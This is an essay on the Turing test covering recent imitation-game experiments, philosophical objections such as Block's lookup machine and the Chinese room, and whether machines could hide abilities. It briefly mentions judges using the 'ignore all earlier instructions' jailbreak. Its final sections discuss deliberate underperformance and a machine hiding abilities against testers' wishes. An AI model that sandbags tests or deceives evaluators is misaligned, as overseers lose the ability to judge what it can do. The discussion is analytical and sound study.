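A newer model did better at this. Segersven and Henttonen (2026), in *Cultural Competence in Context*, ran a three-party test in Finnish with GPT-5.2 in May 2026. They described the experiment to the model and asked it to write a prompt that would make a language model a credible imitator. The resulting prompt described a Finnish student or employee aged 18 to 35. The researchers added only a target length for each answer, matched to the length of the human player's answer.

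They had predicted that the model would fail, because it had probably learned from far less Finnish than English and because everyday Finnish differs a good deal from formal Finnish. Of the 36 judges, 17 picked the human, 16 picked the machine and 3 were undecided. This is a pass, but with so few games it is also compatible with judges who are right about two-thirds of the time. There was no weak opponent like ELIZA to show that these judges could catch one, and matching the lengths removed a possible clue. Still, GPT-5.2 evidently could imitate a plausible Finn without a researcher describing one to it.

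### What the judges asked

Turing imagined a judge asking for a sonnet, a sum and a chess move. In Jones and Bergen's five-minute experiments, judges tested knowledge or reasoning in only 12% of games, and that figure includes questions about current events. They made small talk in 61% of games, asking what the players had done that day or what they did for a living. In 50% they asked about opinions, feelings, humour or experiences, and in 19% they simply asked whether the player was human. (A judge could do several of these in one game.)

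A judge who asks about someone's weekend learns little about how well they reason. The rules allowed harder questions, so a supporter of the test could blame the judges for not asking them. But asking about everyday life may have been sensible, because computers are now so good at sums and chess that a correct answer no longer suggests a human. Jones and Bergen think that people have come to see social intelligence as the hardest thing for a machine to imitate.

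Judges mostly gave reasons to do with the player's manner. They mentioned writing style, such as a typing error, in 27% of cases and the flow of the conversation in 23%. Others wrote that they could just tell. Verdicts based on a player's *lack* of knowledge were among the most accurate. One judge chose a player as the human because they "didn't know something that any AI should know", and another chose a player who had made an error.

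A correct answer raises a candidate's mark in an exam, but in these games it could make the player who gave it lose, and the judge was often right to hold it against them. The Shakespeare expert whom a judge took for a machine lost in the same way. A machine may therefore do better by seeming ignorant. Bergen says the models won by making mistakes as a human would, rather than by displaying their knowledge.

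Asking about human experiences was among the least effective strategies. No language model has been in love or felt the wind on its face, but the models learned from the many people who have written about both. Judges did best when they typed something strange, such as nonsense words, or used a *jailbreak*, a message meant to make a model abandon its role. One example is an order to ignore all earlier instructions, which would merely puzzle a human. Few judges tried either strategy, and Jones and Bergen can't say whether the strategies worked or whether better judges happened to use them. If they did work, they exposed the player as a language model without showing how intelligent it was.

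### What the judges missed

The Finnish judges relied heavily on colloquial language, which often misled them. Finns write quite differently in a chat than in a formal letter, and 16 of the judges took colloquial Finnish as a sign of a human writer at least once. They did so 23 times in total, and were right twice, wrong 15 times and undecided 6 times. In one example from Segersven and Henttonen, a judge asked what advice the players would give their ten-year-old selves. One player wrote, in casual spelling, that things don't always work out and that's fine. The other suggested taking up exercise sooner and buying Bitcoin at eighteen. The judge chose the first as the human because of a missing comma and a slangy verb, and did not mention the advice.

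In earlier imitation games, where members of one human group tried to pass as members of another, language was consistently the most accurate clue. Here it misled judges because their beliefs about machines were outdated, and they underestimated how well the model could write colloquial Finnish. Judges did better when they looked for signs of a personal life, such as memories and tastes, or relied on what they knew about the limits of language models.

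A judge can fail to tell two texts apart because they are alike or because the judge overlooks the differences. Zhao, Pansardi and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond pass or fail*, tried to separate these cases. They gave 3,824 people a short story about something like a lie or a misunderstanding, followed by two written explanations of it, one by a human and one by GPT-4 or GPT-5. Each person made a single choice. Half looked for the human's explanation and half for the machine's. The researchers used only correct explanations, so nobody could find the machine by looking for faulty reasoning.

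People still did better than chance, but less well against the newer model. The sensitivity that Zhao and colleagues report implies that an unbiased judge looking for the human's explanation would be right about 71% of the time against GPT-4 and about 55% of the time against GPT-5. The texts still differed enough for a simple statistical model using a dozen features, such as length, typing errors and punctuation, to tell human from machine with 98% accuracy for GPT-4 and 93% for GPT-5. People kept treating long answers as a sign of a machine, which had worked for GPT-4 but not for GPT-5.

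These results show how a model can become harder to spot for reasons unrelated to the quality of its reasoning. Every explanation from both models was correct, but the two models' text looked different. This was not a Turing test, because nobody had told the models to pose as humans and the judges couldn't ask questions.

### Short games and untrained judges

Marcus argues that the San Diego experiments made the test artificially easy to pass, and credits the researcher Toby Ord with quickly pointing out that the details of the experiments made the result less convincing. Marcus writes that a machine that fools many people for a few minutes may not be able to fool a trained judge for hours. He also thinks the test measures human gullibility, so even a machine that passed a much stricter version would not impress him.

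To answer the complaint about time, Jones and Bergen ran a third experiment, recruiting 205 online workers for 396 games. Each game lasted fifteen minutes, with nearly three times as many messages as before. OpenAI had retired GPT-4.5 by then, so Jones and Bergen used GPT-5. It won 59% of its games and LLaMa-3.1 won 56%, and both passed.

This makes it unlikely that the models passed only because the judges ran out of time, but the extra ten minutes may have helped the judges a little. Among online workers, LLaMa-3.1's win rate was 65% in the five-minute games and 56% in the fifteen-minute ones, and ELIZA's fell from 27% to 17%. LLaMa-3.1's drop is small enough to be due to chance. In the five-minute experiments, though, judges were also more accurate against it in games that lasted longer. These figures don't show what would happen after two hours, and Jones and Bergen say that games of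 an hour or more might be a harder test.

Turing's forecast was about an average judge and five minutes of questioning, so untrained judges fit what he had in mind. Using them is a bigger problem if the aim is to learn how intelligent a machine is, because a weak judge finds only large differences. Jones and Bergen found that people who knew more about language models, or used chatbots more often, were no better at spotting them. But they asked ordinary participants about their habits rather than recruiting experts. They suggest that future experimenters recruit experts, pay judges for accuracy and let them practise with feedback.

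Some evidence suggests that better judges would catch more machines. In the study by Zhao and colleagues, frequent chatbot users were better at picking out GPT-5's answers when told to look for the machine. The San Diego undergraduates, who shared a campus with the human players and asked more questions about logic and mathematics, did better than the online workers whichever strategy they used. One person who tried the public version of Jones and Bergen's game wrote on the Effective Altruism Forum that he opened by asking how many words were in his sentence. The human correctly said nine. The machine said eight, and repeated that answer after claiming to have counted again. This is one anecdote about an unidentified model, and the question wouldn't expose a model that can count, but it shows how much a judge gains by knowing where machines are weak. Segersven and Henttonen cite a test among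 rock climbers in which a language model knew the slang and the facts but couldn't talk convincingly about fear.

Judges also do better when they have more than text to go on. *Human or Machine?* (2026), a test of spoken conversation, reports that human judges correctly classified 84% of the dialogues between a human and a machine. Turing deliberately excluded the voice, so a machine that fails because of how it sounds has not failed his test. *Book your room in the Turing Hotel!* (2026) reports that even in text, participants in group discussions among 17 humans and 19 language models only sometimes mistook a model for a human.

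The charge of gullibility fits the two-party test better than the three-party test, in which even a gullible judge has to reject one of the players. In the San Diego three-party test, judges usually rejected ELIZA. Asking questions also seems to help judges. In *GPT-4 is Judged More Human than Humans*, Rathi, Taylor and colleagues found that people who read transcripts of other people's games were less accurate than the judges who had asked the questions.

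Jones and Bergen's main reply to the charge that machines pass by using tricks also relies on the three-party design. Because the machine faces a real human in every game, it can't pass just by seeming plausible. It has to seem more human than about half of the people it plays against. They conclude that a machine can't pass by tricks alone, though it may fail for superficial reasons.

The first part of this is right, and it separates their result from Goostman's, but the conclusion doesn't quite follow. Competing with a human raises the standard, but the judge still decides what to compare, and a trick can win if the judge compares the wrong thing. Every time the Finnish judges trusted colloquial spelling, they had a real human's answer in front of them, and they still usually chose the machine. But a machine can't get through the rest of the conversation with tricks alone. Each reply has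 to make sense as an answer to an unpredictable question, and a missing comma can't make up for one that doesn't. ELIZA could be rude and sarcastic, and it still lost most of its games.

### More human than the humans

A win rate of 73% is odd if the test measures whether judges can tell two players apart. Anyone who reversed every verdict in GPT-4.5's games would have identified the human 73% of the time. So the judges were responding to a difference between the players, but they usually drew the wrong conclusion about which one was human. Jones and Bergen acknowledge that in one sense this is a failure to be indistinguishable, but they reply that people also differ in how human they seem. If two people played against each other, judges might well pick one more often for their personality or writing style, and a machine can be better than most people at seeming human, just as it can be better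 at writing code.

Jones and Bergen's explanation is that judges compare a player with their own ideas of a human and of an AI, rather than measuring how human the player is. On this account, GPT-4.5 fitted the judges' idea of a human, or differed from their idea of an AI, more than the real people did. Those people had no coaching, and Jones and Bergen suggest that they might have done as well as the model if they had also been told to play an introverted 19-year-old who uses slang.

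If a pass showed that the machine was as intelligent as its human opponent, a score of 73% would presumably show that it was more intelligent, which nobody involved claims. The score also depends on the judges' habits. If judges read about the experiment and started to distrust slang, GPT-4.5's win rate with the same prompt would fall, although neither the model nor its human opponents had become more or less intelligent.

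Segersven and Henttonen prefer to see the test as a measure of whether a player can pass as a member of a particular social world. They add that this takes more competence than critics allow when they dismiss a pass as surface mimicry, because people usually acquire that competence by living in a community for years. In earlier research with the same kind of game, even second-generation Finnish Somalis, who had grown up in Finland, found it hard to pass as members of the Finnish majority. GPT-5.2 passed as a Finn in a separate experiment, with different judges and a different task, but it would be absurd to conclude that it is more intelligent than the Finnish Somalis.

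## Could something pass without thinking as we do?

When GPT-5.2 passed as a Finn, the judges could read its replies but couldn't see how it produced them. A player might give the same replies by reasoning much as a person does, by reasoning quite differently, or without reasoning at all. In *Psychologism and Behaviorism* (1981), the philosopher Ned Block imagines humans meeting Martians who behave just as we do. The two peoples trade, write for each other's journals and enjoy each other's films. Then their psychologists discover that Martian minds work very differently from human ones. Block thinks it would be crude chauvinism to conclude that the Martians are not intelligent.

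That seems right, so something could pass without thinking as we do and still be thinking. Block's more famous example is supposed to show that something could pass without thinking at all. By "intelligent" he means able to think at all, but the example still matters for relative intelligence. If a machine with no intelligence could pass, passing wouldn't show even the minimum ability that the test's defenders want to attribute to it.

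### A machine that looks everything up

Block points out that a person can type only so much in an hour, so the number of possible hour-long conversations is finite, and in principle someone could list them all. He imagines a very large team of programmers going through the list and keeping every conversation in which one speaker's replies are sensible. A nonsensical reply counts as sensible if the other speaker asked for nonsense. To give the replies a consistent personality, the team might choose what Block's Aunt Bertha would say.

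The machine holds these conversations on tape. When the judge types a sentence, the machine finds the conversations that begin with it, picks one at random and types the second sentence. When the judge answers, the machine finds the conversations that begin with all three sentences so far, picks one and types the fourth. It repeats this until the hour is up.

The machine has a sensible answer to every question the judge might ask, because its programmers thought of them all beforehand. Yet Block says it has "the intelligence of a toaster". It only matches strings of letters and copies out the next one. If it makes a good pun, a programmer thought of that pun in advance as a reply to the judge's exact remark.

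Block concludes that whether behaviour is intelligent depends partly on the process that produces it, a view he calls *psychologism*. This view excludes only some ways of producing sensible replies, so beings that process information differently from us, such as the Martians, can still be intelligent.

Block rejects the objection that any machine's cleverness really belongs to its programmers. Engineers could give a machine general methods for learning and solving problems, and whatever it then worked out would be its own, just as our intelligence is our own even if our parents put enormous effort into it. He compares his own machine to a man called Jones, who plays chess against two grandmasters at once and does brilliantly against both by copying each one's moves onto the other board, so that the grandmasters are really playing each other. *The Turing Test as Interactive Proof* (Shieber,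 2007) gives a six-line program that does the same with conversation. It takes two Turing tests at once and forwards each judge's messages to the other judge. Both judges find their partner convincingly human because they are really talking to each other.

A transcript can therefore be full of intelligence that doesn't belong to the player. Large language models learn from human writing, so their replies might be echoes too. By Block's standard, that depends on how the model produced each reply. A pun is an echo if the model reproduced it from someone's answer to the same remark online, but it is the model's own if the model put it together from what it had learned about words and how they sound. Gilestro adds in *The Mimicry Trap* that nobody discounts a human expert's knowledge because it came from books.

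### The size of the table

English text carries roughly one bit of information per character, so each additional character about doubles the number of likely texts. Random letters would carry nearly five bits each, but English is much more predictable. A conversation of 1,000 characters, about 200 words or a minute of speech, could therefore go in about 2^1,000 ways, or 10^301. The observable universe contains some 10^80 atoms. If every atom could hold one conversation, the table would still contain only one in 10^221 of the possible conversations.

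Cleverer storage shrinks the table, but not enough. The table needs only one reply to each thing the judge might say, so its size depends only on the judge's half of the conversation. If the judge types 500 of the 1,000 characters, the table needs about 2^500 entries, or 10^150, which is still far too many to store. Block himself suggests this saving, by arranging the conversations as a branching tree. He also suggests holding the test in Basic English, which has only 850 words. But he admits that such measures only postpone the combinatorial explosion. A judge can still defeat the programmers by talking a little longer than the longest conversation they can store.

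Block estimated that a look-up machine would need 10^1,500 strings for an hour-long test. Such a machine would be too big to build, but his argument only requires it to be logically possible, because he is attacking a definition. If intelligence simply *is* the capacity to reply sensibly, then something with that capacity but no intelligence should be impossible in the way that a married bachelor is impossible. Block also speculated that matter might be infinitely divisible, in which case the tapes holding the strings might fit into something the size of a head.

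Shieber answers that current physics rules this out, because a region of space can hold only a limited amount of information, whatever matter is made of. Even if the machine could store a bit in every smallest meaningful volume of space, the accessible universe would hold fewer than 10^200 bits. The largest possible table could therefore pass a test of only about 670 characters, which take less than a minute to speak. Mistakes about the physics would hardly change this limit, since doubling the storage adds only one character. If the universe could hold 10^1,200 bits, the limit would be around 4,000 characters, or 800 words.

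In *There Can Be No Turing-Test-Passing Memorizing Machines* (2014), Shieber shortened the estimate further. A memorising machine has to fetch its answers from a table, and no signal travels faster than light, so a machine whose table filled the universe would take billions of years to reply. He calculated that no memorising machine could last longer than about 27 seconds in the test. One with a radius of one mile that stored a trillion bits in every cubic centimetre would last less than six seconds.

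The same arithmetic applies to LLaMa-3.1-405B, a real language model that passed in San Diego. It contains 405 billion adjustable numbers, which take up about 6.5 trillion bits at 16 bits each. A table of that size would cover conversations of about 43 characters, or fewer than ten words. The model passed in fifteen-minute games, so it can't have been looking up whole conversations. It may still have memorised particular phrases and passages, as people do.

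### A pass as an interactive proof

Even if a table of every possible conversation would be too large to store, any one conversation is short and easy to store. A machine that happened to have a recording of exactly the conversation it was about to have would pass without thinking. The judge therefore needs some reason to think the machine could also have answered the questions she didn't ask.

Shieber finds that reason in computer science, in a procedure called an *interactive proof*, where one party convinces another of something by answering questions it couldn't have predicted. Suppose Peter claims that two enormous networks of points and lines are different, and not the same network drawn in two ways. Victoria can't check this herself because the calculation would take far too long. She secretly picks one of the networks, scrambles it by relabelling its points, and asks Peter which of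 the two it came from. Peter can work out the answer if the networks differ, but if they are the same, the scrambled copy could have come from either and he can only guess. If she repeats the test twenty times, the chance that he would guess correctly every time is about one in a million. Twenty correct answers wouldn't give Victoria a logical proof, but it would be unreasonable for her to doubt him.

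In the Turing test, the judge plays Victoria's part. Shieber compares the judge's questions to darts thrown at random at a board that is partly red. If 75 of 100 darts land on red, red probably covers more than half the board. Likewise, suppose a player could reply sensibly in at most half of all possible tests. Shieber calculates that its chance of doing so in over 75% of 100 randomly chosen tests is at most about one in 500. For 1,000 tests, it is about one in 10^27. A player that does this well can therefore almost certainly handle more than half of all possible tests. It couldn't have stored even half of them, since half of 2^1,000 is 2^999, so it must have some compact way of working out its replies.

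Shieber's argument means the test can still provide evidence about machines that someone could actually build. He grants Block's logical point, and says that he has only defeated one argument against the test and hasn't shown that everything that passes is intelligent. But the logical possibility of a lookup table bigger than the universe gives a judge no reason to doubt a real machine that passes.

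The argument is less secure when applied to actual experiments, because Shieber's calculation assumes that judges draw their questions at random from everything they could ask. The San Diego judges made small talk in most of their games, and a machine could prepare for small talk with far less storage than for conversation in general. Shieber warns about the "cooked demo", in which the questioner keeps to topics she knows the machine can handle. Nobody in San Diego did this deliberately, but the small talk had much the same effect.

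Block points out that real people misread questions, get bored and ramble, so a machine that only has to do as well as most people might manage with a smaller table and some tricks like ELIZA's. *On the Claim that a Table-Lookup Program Could Pass the Turing Test* (2014) objects that the table must be exhaustive and must not depend on vaguely imagined tricks. Those are reasonable requirements for a thought experiment, but an engineer doesn't have to meet them. Building such a hybrid would show whether it could pass, though ELIZA's own results in San Diego aren't encouraging.

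A compact method doesn't have to resemble ours either. Block describes a computer that calculates the movements of every particle in your body to work out what your fingers would type. This machine doesn't need a bigger table for a longer conversation, because it keeps solving the same equations. Block thinks it isn't intelligent either. This is much harder to accept than his verdict on the look-up machine, since the calculation has to track everything that happens in your brain while you think. Block may have had doubts about cases like this himself. Shieber reports that Block made a similar claim about a robot that consults a description of someone's psychology to decide what to do, and later said the claim went too far.

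### The Chinese room

The other famous argument that something could pass without understanding anything comes from the philosopher John Searle. In 1980, he described a man who knows no Chinese and sits in a room with a book of rules in English. People outside pass him questions in Chinese. He recognises the characters only by their shapes, follows the rules and passes back other characters, which the people outside take for a fluent speaker's answers. Searle argues that the man doesn't understand Chinese, and that a computer running the same program has nothing that the man lacks, so it doesn't understand Chinese either. Shieber's arithmetic doesn't refute this argument, because the rules don't have to be a giant table and can be as ingenious as any programmer could make them.

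The usual response, the *systems reply*, is that the man is only one part of the system, and the whole system, including the rules and his notes, may understand Chinese even though he doesn't. Gilestro, a neurobiologist, supports this reply by comparing the system to the brain. Broca's area, a region that processes grammar, doesn't understand language on its own, and neither does any single neuron. If a whole could never understand what its parts don't, people wouldn't understand language either.

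Searle's answer was to let the man learn the rules by heart and work in his head. The whole system is then inside him, and he still doesn't know what any of the characters mean. This is a good answer if the man's own report settles what is going on inside him, but one of Gilestro's examples gives some reason to doubt this. Surgeons sometimes treat severe epilepsy by cutting the connection between the two halves of the brain. If an experimenter then shows the word "walk" only to the right half, the patient gets up and walks. The left half controls speech but never saw the word, so when asked why, the patient says something like "I wanted to get a drink." Something in the patient understood the instruction, though the patient would sincerely deny having seen one. The example doesn't show that the man with the rules in his head contains something that understands Chinese, but it does show that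 his saying "I don't understand a word" isn't conclusive.

We can compare two minds without settling much of this dispute. The thought experiment stipulates that the room answers as well as a Chinese speaker, so if someone passes in a contract and asks for the flaw in it, the room finds the flaw. (A real man with a rule book might need centuries, which would count against him, but a computer wouldn't.) Under the working definition, which counts only results, the room is as able as the speaker at anything people can do by exchanging notes. If Searle is right, the two still differ enormously, because only the speaker understands the answers. Someone who thinks intelligence requires understanding will say the room isn't intelligent, but will expect exactly the same answers from it as someone who uses the working definition.

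### The case for trusting a pass

Shieber compares a cold with a foreign language to explain what the test's defenders and critics disagree about. Peter can fake a cold to get out of school, because a real cold has a hidden cause and he can cough without it. But if Pietro has chatted with you in perfect Italian for an hour, it would be silly to say he is only faking fluency to win a scholarship. The test's defenders think intelligence is like fluency. Shieber adds that it clearly is in the everyday sense of "smart", since nobody says that a pupil with straight A's and top exam scores is just pretending to be clever.

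He mentions this sense only to set it aside, since the test is about whether a machine can think, but it matters for relative intelligence. A player can't fake the ability to solve a hard problem in front of the judge unless somebody is feeding it the answers, as the grandmasters fed Jones his moves.

The philosopher James Moor defended the test in 1976, arguing that a pass is good inductive evidence, though not proof, that a machine thinks. He held that later evidence could overturn this conclusion. A judge who opened the machine and found Aunt Bertha's answers on tape would change her mind. According to Shieber, the philosopher Douglas Stalker replied that a computational procedure better explained the machine's success. Moor answered that intelligence explained it at least as well.

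Moor seems to have the stronger argument, because the two explanations are compatible. *Has AI Succeeded?* (Rapaport, 2026) compares the claim that a language model only makes statistical predictions to the claim that human thought is only neurons firing. A person's neurons fire when she answers a question, but that is no reason to deny that she understood it. A procedure undermines the evidence of intelligence only if it could produce the replies without intelligence, as looking them up in a table could.

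A pass is also weaker evidence if someone built the machine to pass. The essay *The flawed Turing test* predicts that the first thing to pass will lack whatever quality the test is supposed to detect. It cites Goodhart's law, which says that a measure becomes less reliable once people aim at it. Passing an exam, for example, shows less about a pupil who has practised on a hundred past papers than about one who hasn't prepared. The San Diego models got some coaching of this kind from their prompts. Coaching weakens the evidence but doesn't remove it, because even a coached player has to answer questions it wasn't prepared for.

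Daniel Dennett rested his defence of the test on those questions. In 1985, he called it "plenty strong enough as a test of thinking" and challenged anyone to improve on it. He argued that nothing could keep up an open conversation unless it could also do indefinitely many other intelligent things. An exchange that Turing imagined in his 1950 paper shows why this is plausible. The judge asks whether "a spring day" wouldn't do as well as "a summer's day" in the first line of the player's sonnet, and the player says that it wouldn't scan. The judge then suggests "a winter's day", which would scan, and the player objects that nobody wants to be compared to a winter's day. The player has to know about metre and how people feel about winter, and recognise which of these matters for each question, and the judge could ask about anything next.

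Dennett's defence is strongest for a test with demanding judges. Rapaport applies Dennett's later distinction between "friendly conversation" and "aggressive probing" to language models. A *credulous* judge has an ordinary chat and notices nothing amiss. People act as credulous judges without realising it when they accept a search engine's AI-written answer as they would a knowledgeable person's. An *incredulous* judge is an expert who sets out to expose the machine. Rapaport thinks language models have clearly satisfied the credulous public but have not won general acceptance from incredulous judges.

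This explains a good deal of the disagreement about whether machines have passed. But Rapaport's incredulous judges may reject a machine because they notice that its language isn't quite human, or because they find that it lacks something they consider part of intelligence. French argued that judges who reject a machine for its phrasing alone learn little about its ability.

Rapaport also thinks that whether we take a machine to be intelligent matters more than what intelligence really is. He compares the judge in a Turing test to the judge of a cooking contest. The losing chef isn't necessarily a bad chef, and a judge who hates blue cheese may mark down a dish that everyone else loves. His view is close to Proudfoot's reading of Turing. If it is right, a verdict partly reflects the judge's tastes, and we would need many judges with different tastes before we could use their verdicts to compare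 the chefs.

### The actor and the role

People who watch an actor play Hamlet learn that Hamlet wants to avenge his father, but not what the actor wants. GPT-4.5 was also playing a part in San Diego, so what the judges heard about its character's weekend, tastes and plans was evidence about the role. They couldn't question the model itself, because it gave every answer in character.

Abilities are harder for an actor to fake. Someone who plays a mathematician and proves new theorems on request is a mathematician. Block notes that a person could pretend perfectly to be in pain without being in pain, but that it's hard to see how an unintelligent being could pretend perfectly to be intelligent. He offers the look-up machine as the exception. So a pass can be good evidence of what a machine can do and still leave most other things about it unknown.

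A machine could pass the test with goals very different from ours. Behaviour depends on beliefs and wants together, so very different combinations can produce the same behaviour. If a judge mentioned a bad day, the same kind reply could come from a machine that cared about the judge, one that cared only about winning, or one that wanted nothing and merely produced likely text. Asking them about their goals wouldn't help, because the game requires all three to answer as a human would. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out that a machine that refused on moral grounds to lie would be easy to catch, since the judge could just ask whether it was a machine. A machine that passes is therefore able to deceive people when the game calls for it. A decent person in its place would do the same, so we can infer little from this about how the machine behaves the rest of the time.

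A pass is even weaker evidence of whether the machine has experiences. Gilestro defends the intelligence of language models but leaves consciousness out of his argument, because a system might be intelligent without feeling anything, or feel something without being very intelligent. The player's own testimony is worthless on this point, because the game requires a machine to pose as a human. If a language model writes that it burnt its tongue on its coffee this morning, the statement is false whether or not the model has an inner life. A machine with experiences utterly unlike ours would have to hide them and describe human ones instead.

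A judge could stop the game and ask the machine to explain its answers. The computer scientist Lance Fortnow did something similar when he asked ChatGPT why it had used female pronouns in a translation about Vera T. Sós. It answered that Vera is a woman's name. Rapaport asked Fortnow how he knew that this was the real explanation and not just more statistical parroting. The answer was sensible, but so was the split-brain patient's remark about wanting a drink. A plausible reason isn't always the real one, and a model trained on millions of human explanations can produce a plausible one for almost anything.

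The judge also has to guess how the player would behave outside the conversation. With a human player, that guess is usually good. If a woman talks sensibly about recipes for an hour, she can almost certainly boil an egg, recognise her sister and find her way home. The conversation doesn't guarantee any of this, but we expect it because we have known many people, and in people these abilities go together. Nobody has such experience with a new and very different mind. Shieber's interactive proof doesn't support the guess either, because it covers only conversations like the ones the judges had, in which the player was always trying to pass for a human.

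Block's humans knew much more about their Martians. They had traded and worked with them, and had seen what the Martians did when nobody was asking them to seem human.

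## Could a machine hide its abilities, by passing or by failing on purpose?

To seem human, a machine has to hide whatever it does better than a human. It might also fail the test on purpose to seem less able than a human. In both cases the judge would underestimate it. Hiding abilities to pass is part of the test, and Turing planned for it. Failing on purpose is mostly a theme of science fiction, although experimenters have seen language models do something like it on other tests.

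### A forgotten carry

The player in Turing's specimen dialogue spends about thirty seconds adding 34957 to 70764 and answers 105621. The right total is 105721, so only the hundreds digit is wrong. In that column, 9, 7 and the 1 carried from the tens make 17, but the player wrote 6 instead of 7, which is what you get if you forget the carry.

IEEE Spectrum's *Turing's Error* interprets the mistake as a deliberate joke for alert readers, since a mathematician as good as Turing is unlikely to have left it there by accident. That is plausible but not certain, because good mathematicians also forget to carry digits, and Turing never comments on the total. He also doesn't say whether a human or a machine is answering.

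Whatever Turing meant by the sum, he had thought of having the machine make mistakes on purpose. Later in the paper he discusses the claim that a judge could unmask a machine by setting it arithmetic problems, because machines can't make mistakes. He replies that a machine programmed for the game would deliberately make mistakes to confuse the judge. He adds that a machine with a mechanical fault would probably give itself away by choosing an unsuitable sort of mistake. A forgotten carry is suitable because people often make that mistake, but an answer of 12 wouldn't fool a judge.

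He also separates two kinds of machine mistake. In an *error of functioning*, a part breaks and the machine does something its designers didn't intend. In an *error of conclusion*, the machine produces a false statement, which it can do while every part works perfectly. A machine that adds correctly but types 105621 on purpose makes only an error of conclusion, which the judge naturally takes for a weakness.

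Turing gives a neater example when he discusses the differential analyser, a calculating machine that works with continuously varying quantities and so gives slightly inexact answers. To pass for one, he suggests, a more accurate digital computer could give the value of pi as 3.14 a little over half the time, and otherwise choose among 3.12, 3.13, 3.15 and 3.16 with suitable probabilities. Its answers would look the same whether it could calculate pi to five decimal places or five million.

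A player can also hide an ability by declining to use it. In Turing's paper, the player who claims never to have been good at poetry could be the same machine that defends its sonnet a few pages later.

In the 1952 broadcast, Turing said the machine would be "permitted all sorts of tricks so as to appear more man-like". Proudfoot, who quotes this in her IEEE Spectrum article, adds that the machine could dodge awkward questions by posing as a foreigner who doesn't know the local culture well.

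### A model told to know less

The persona prompt that Jones and Bergen gave their models describes a 19-year-old who likes video games and is a bit nerdy. This person doesn't have "expansive world knowledge" and doesn't pretend to. They speak only American English, never end a sentence with a full stop, leave out apostrophes, and mostly reply in fewer than five words. GPT-4.5 could write in many languages and had far broader knowledge than any teenager, so playing this persona meant hiding much of its ability. The short replies probably helped, because they gave it fewer chances to reveal that ability or make a mistake.

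The models also had to hide their speed. Before sending each message, the program waited for a number of seconds given roughly by

1 + 0.3 × (characters in the reply) + 0.03 × (characters in the message it answers) + a random pause.

The delay included 0.3 seconds per character of the reply to imitate typing, 0.03 seconds per character of the question to imitate reading, and a random pause to imitate thinking. A 30-character reply to a 60-character question would therefore arrive after 1 + 9 + 1.8 = 11.8 seconds plus the pause, though both rates varied slightly from one message to the next.

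If a judge had given the model Turing's sum, the answer would have arrived after about three and a half seconds plus the pause. The pause didn't depend on how hard the question was, whereas Turing's imaginary player takes twice as long over the sum as over the chess move. The formula therefore hid the model's typing speed better than its calculating speed. This probably made little difference in San Diego, where few judges asked for sums.

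This limits what a judge can learn from a pass. Suppose a human would get 60 out of 100 on a set of questions, and three machines could get 40, 60 and 100. If all three do their best to look human, the weakest still gets 40 and the other two both get 60. The judge can tell that the weakest machine falls short, but can't tell the other two apart. A pass can reveal abilities up to the human level but none above it. In San Diego the limit was even lower, because the models were playing a teenager who didn't know much.

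The one exception is skill at imitation. A machine has to know how people add before it can convincingly fake an error like forgetting to carry a digit, and it could be better than any person at predicting which mistakes people make. The judge would see the results of that skill but probably wouldn't recognise it as a skill.

### Who decides to hide?

Eugene Goostman's programmers made it pose as a foreign teenager to excuse its bad answers. According to critics cited by IEEE Spectrum, the designers of Google's voice assistant Duplex also added the "umms" and "ahhs" that impressed audiences. In San Diego, people wrote the sentence about not having expansive world knowledge. In each case, people had arranged for the machine to hide something or to seem to have something it lacked.

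Jones and Bergen ask whether a prompted model's behaviour belongs to the model or to the people who wrote the prompt, and they call this "a distinction without a difference". That may be fair when judging whether the model passed, but the distinction matters when judging what the model is hiding, because the people who wrote the prompt know what it tells the model to conceal and can delete it. Without the persona, GPT-4.5 will discuss the Habsburgs at length.

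Turing's machine has more control over how it hides its abilities. Its programmers give it the goal of confusing the judge, and it works out during the game which mistakes will do that. GPT-5.2 had even more control in the Finnish experiment, where it wrote its own character, but it did so because the researchers asked it to. A machine that hid its abilities on its own initiative would have to adopt that goal without being given it, perhaps against the wishes of the people running the test. They couldn't stop it by deleting a prompt, and they might not know it was hiding anything.

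### Taking the pretence out of the test

The philosopher Markus Pantsar argues in *Intelligence is not deception* (2025) that the Turing test should not reward pretence, because deception and intelligence can each exist without the other. Many birds pretend to be injured to distract a predator, and biologists usually attribute this to instinct rather than intelligence. An animal may also be intelligent in other ways but have no talent for deception. Pantsar thinks this second problem is worse for machines. People generally want to know when they are dealing with a computer, so developers have little reason to build one that can hide what it is. An intelligent machine may therefore fail the test because it can't deceive.

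Turing would probably have agreed with some of this. Pantsar grants that Turing didn't see deception as a mark of intelligence and needed it only because of the game's rules. He also notes that Turing warned against training machines specially for the test. One way to make the game fairer is to return to its literal form, where the man and the machine both pretend to be a woman, so both have to deceive the judge. Pantsar prefers that version, but he would rather not make deception the task at all.

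His alternative is a *community-based intelligence test*. The experimenters introduce an AI into an existing group of people, such as a community of mathematicians, the way a new human member would join. The others work and correspond with it, unaware that it is a machine or that they are taking part in a test. After enough exchanges, the experimenters ask whether anyone recognised the newcomer as a computer. If nobody did, it passes.

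Some deception remains, because the experimenters have to conceal that the newcomer is a computer and may have to give it a human-looking identity. Pantsar accepts this, but he objects to designing the machine's *answers* to deceive. Ideally, its developers would have built it to do good mathematics, without the test in mind. It might have learned by copying mathematicians, as children learn by copying adults, but it wouldn't be designed to pass for a human mathematician. The result would apply only to mathematics, since Pantsar thinks the experts in each field are the best judges of intelligence in it.

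Months of mathematical work would surely reveal more about a machine than five minutes of small talk, but the test still couldn't measure abilities above the human level. If the newcomer proved three important theorems in its first week, its colleagues would guess that it was a computer, and it would fail. Turing's machine would have slowed down to avoid being identified. The mathematicians' opinion of the proofs would be far better evidence of the machine's ability than whether they guessed that it was a computer. Another revision that Pantsar mentions, Damassino's *Questioning Turing Test*, comes closer to using such evidence. In that test, the machine conducts an enquiry, as a doctor or a detective would, and the judge assesses how well it does.

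Pantsar's test may be more useful against machines that fail on purpose. If nobody tells the machine about the test, it is less likely to realise that it is being tested.

### Clever enough to fail

According to a popular saying, any AI smart enough to pass a Turing test is smart enough to fail it. Goodreads' *Turing Test Quotes* attributes the saying to Ian McDonald's *River of Gods*, a 2004 science fiction novel set in near-future India (couchtomoon, 2015, *Rich and Dazzling*). Gigaom also credits McDonald, but its version has "know how to fail" where Goodreads has "know to fail".

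Knowing *to* fail requires a reason to fail, as well as knowing *how*. Any machine that can hold a conversation could fail by typing gibberish. The machines in McDonald's novel also have a good reason to fail, because the law bans the most capable AIs and special police hunt them down. Anyone applying the claim outside the novel has to explain why a machine would want to appear less intelligent.

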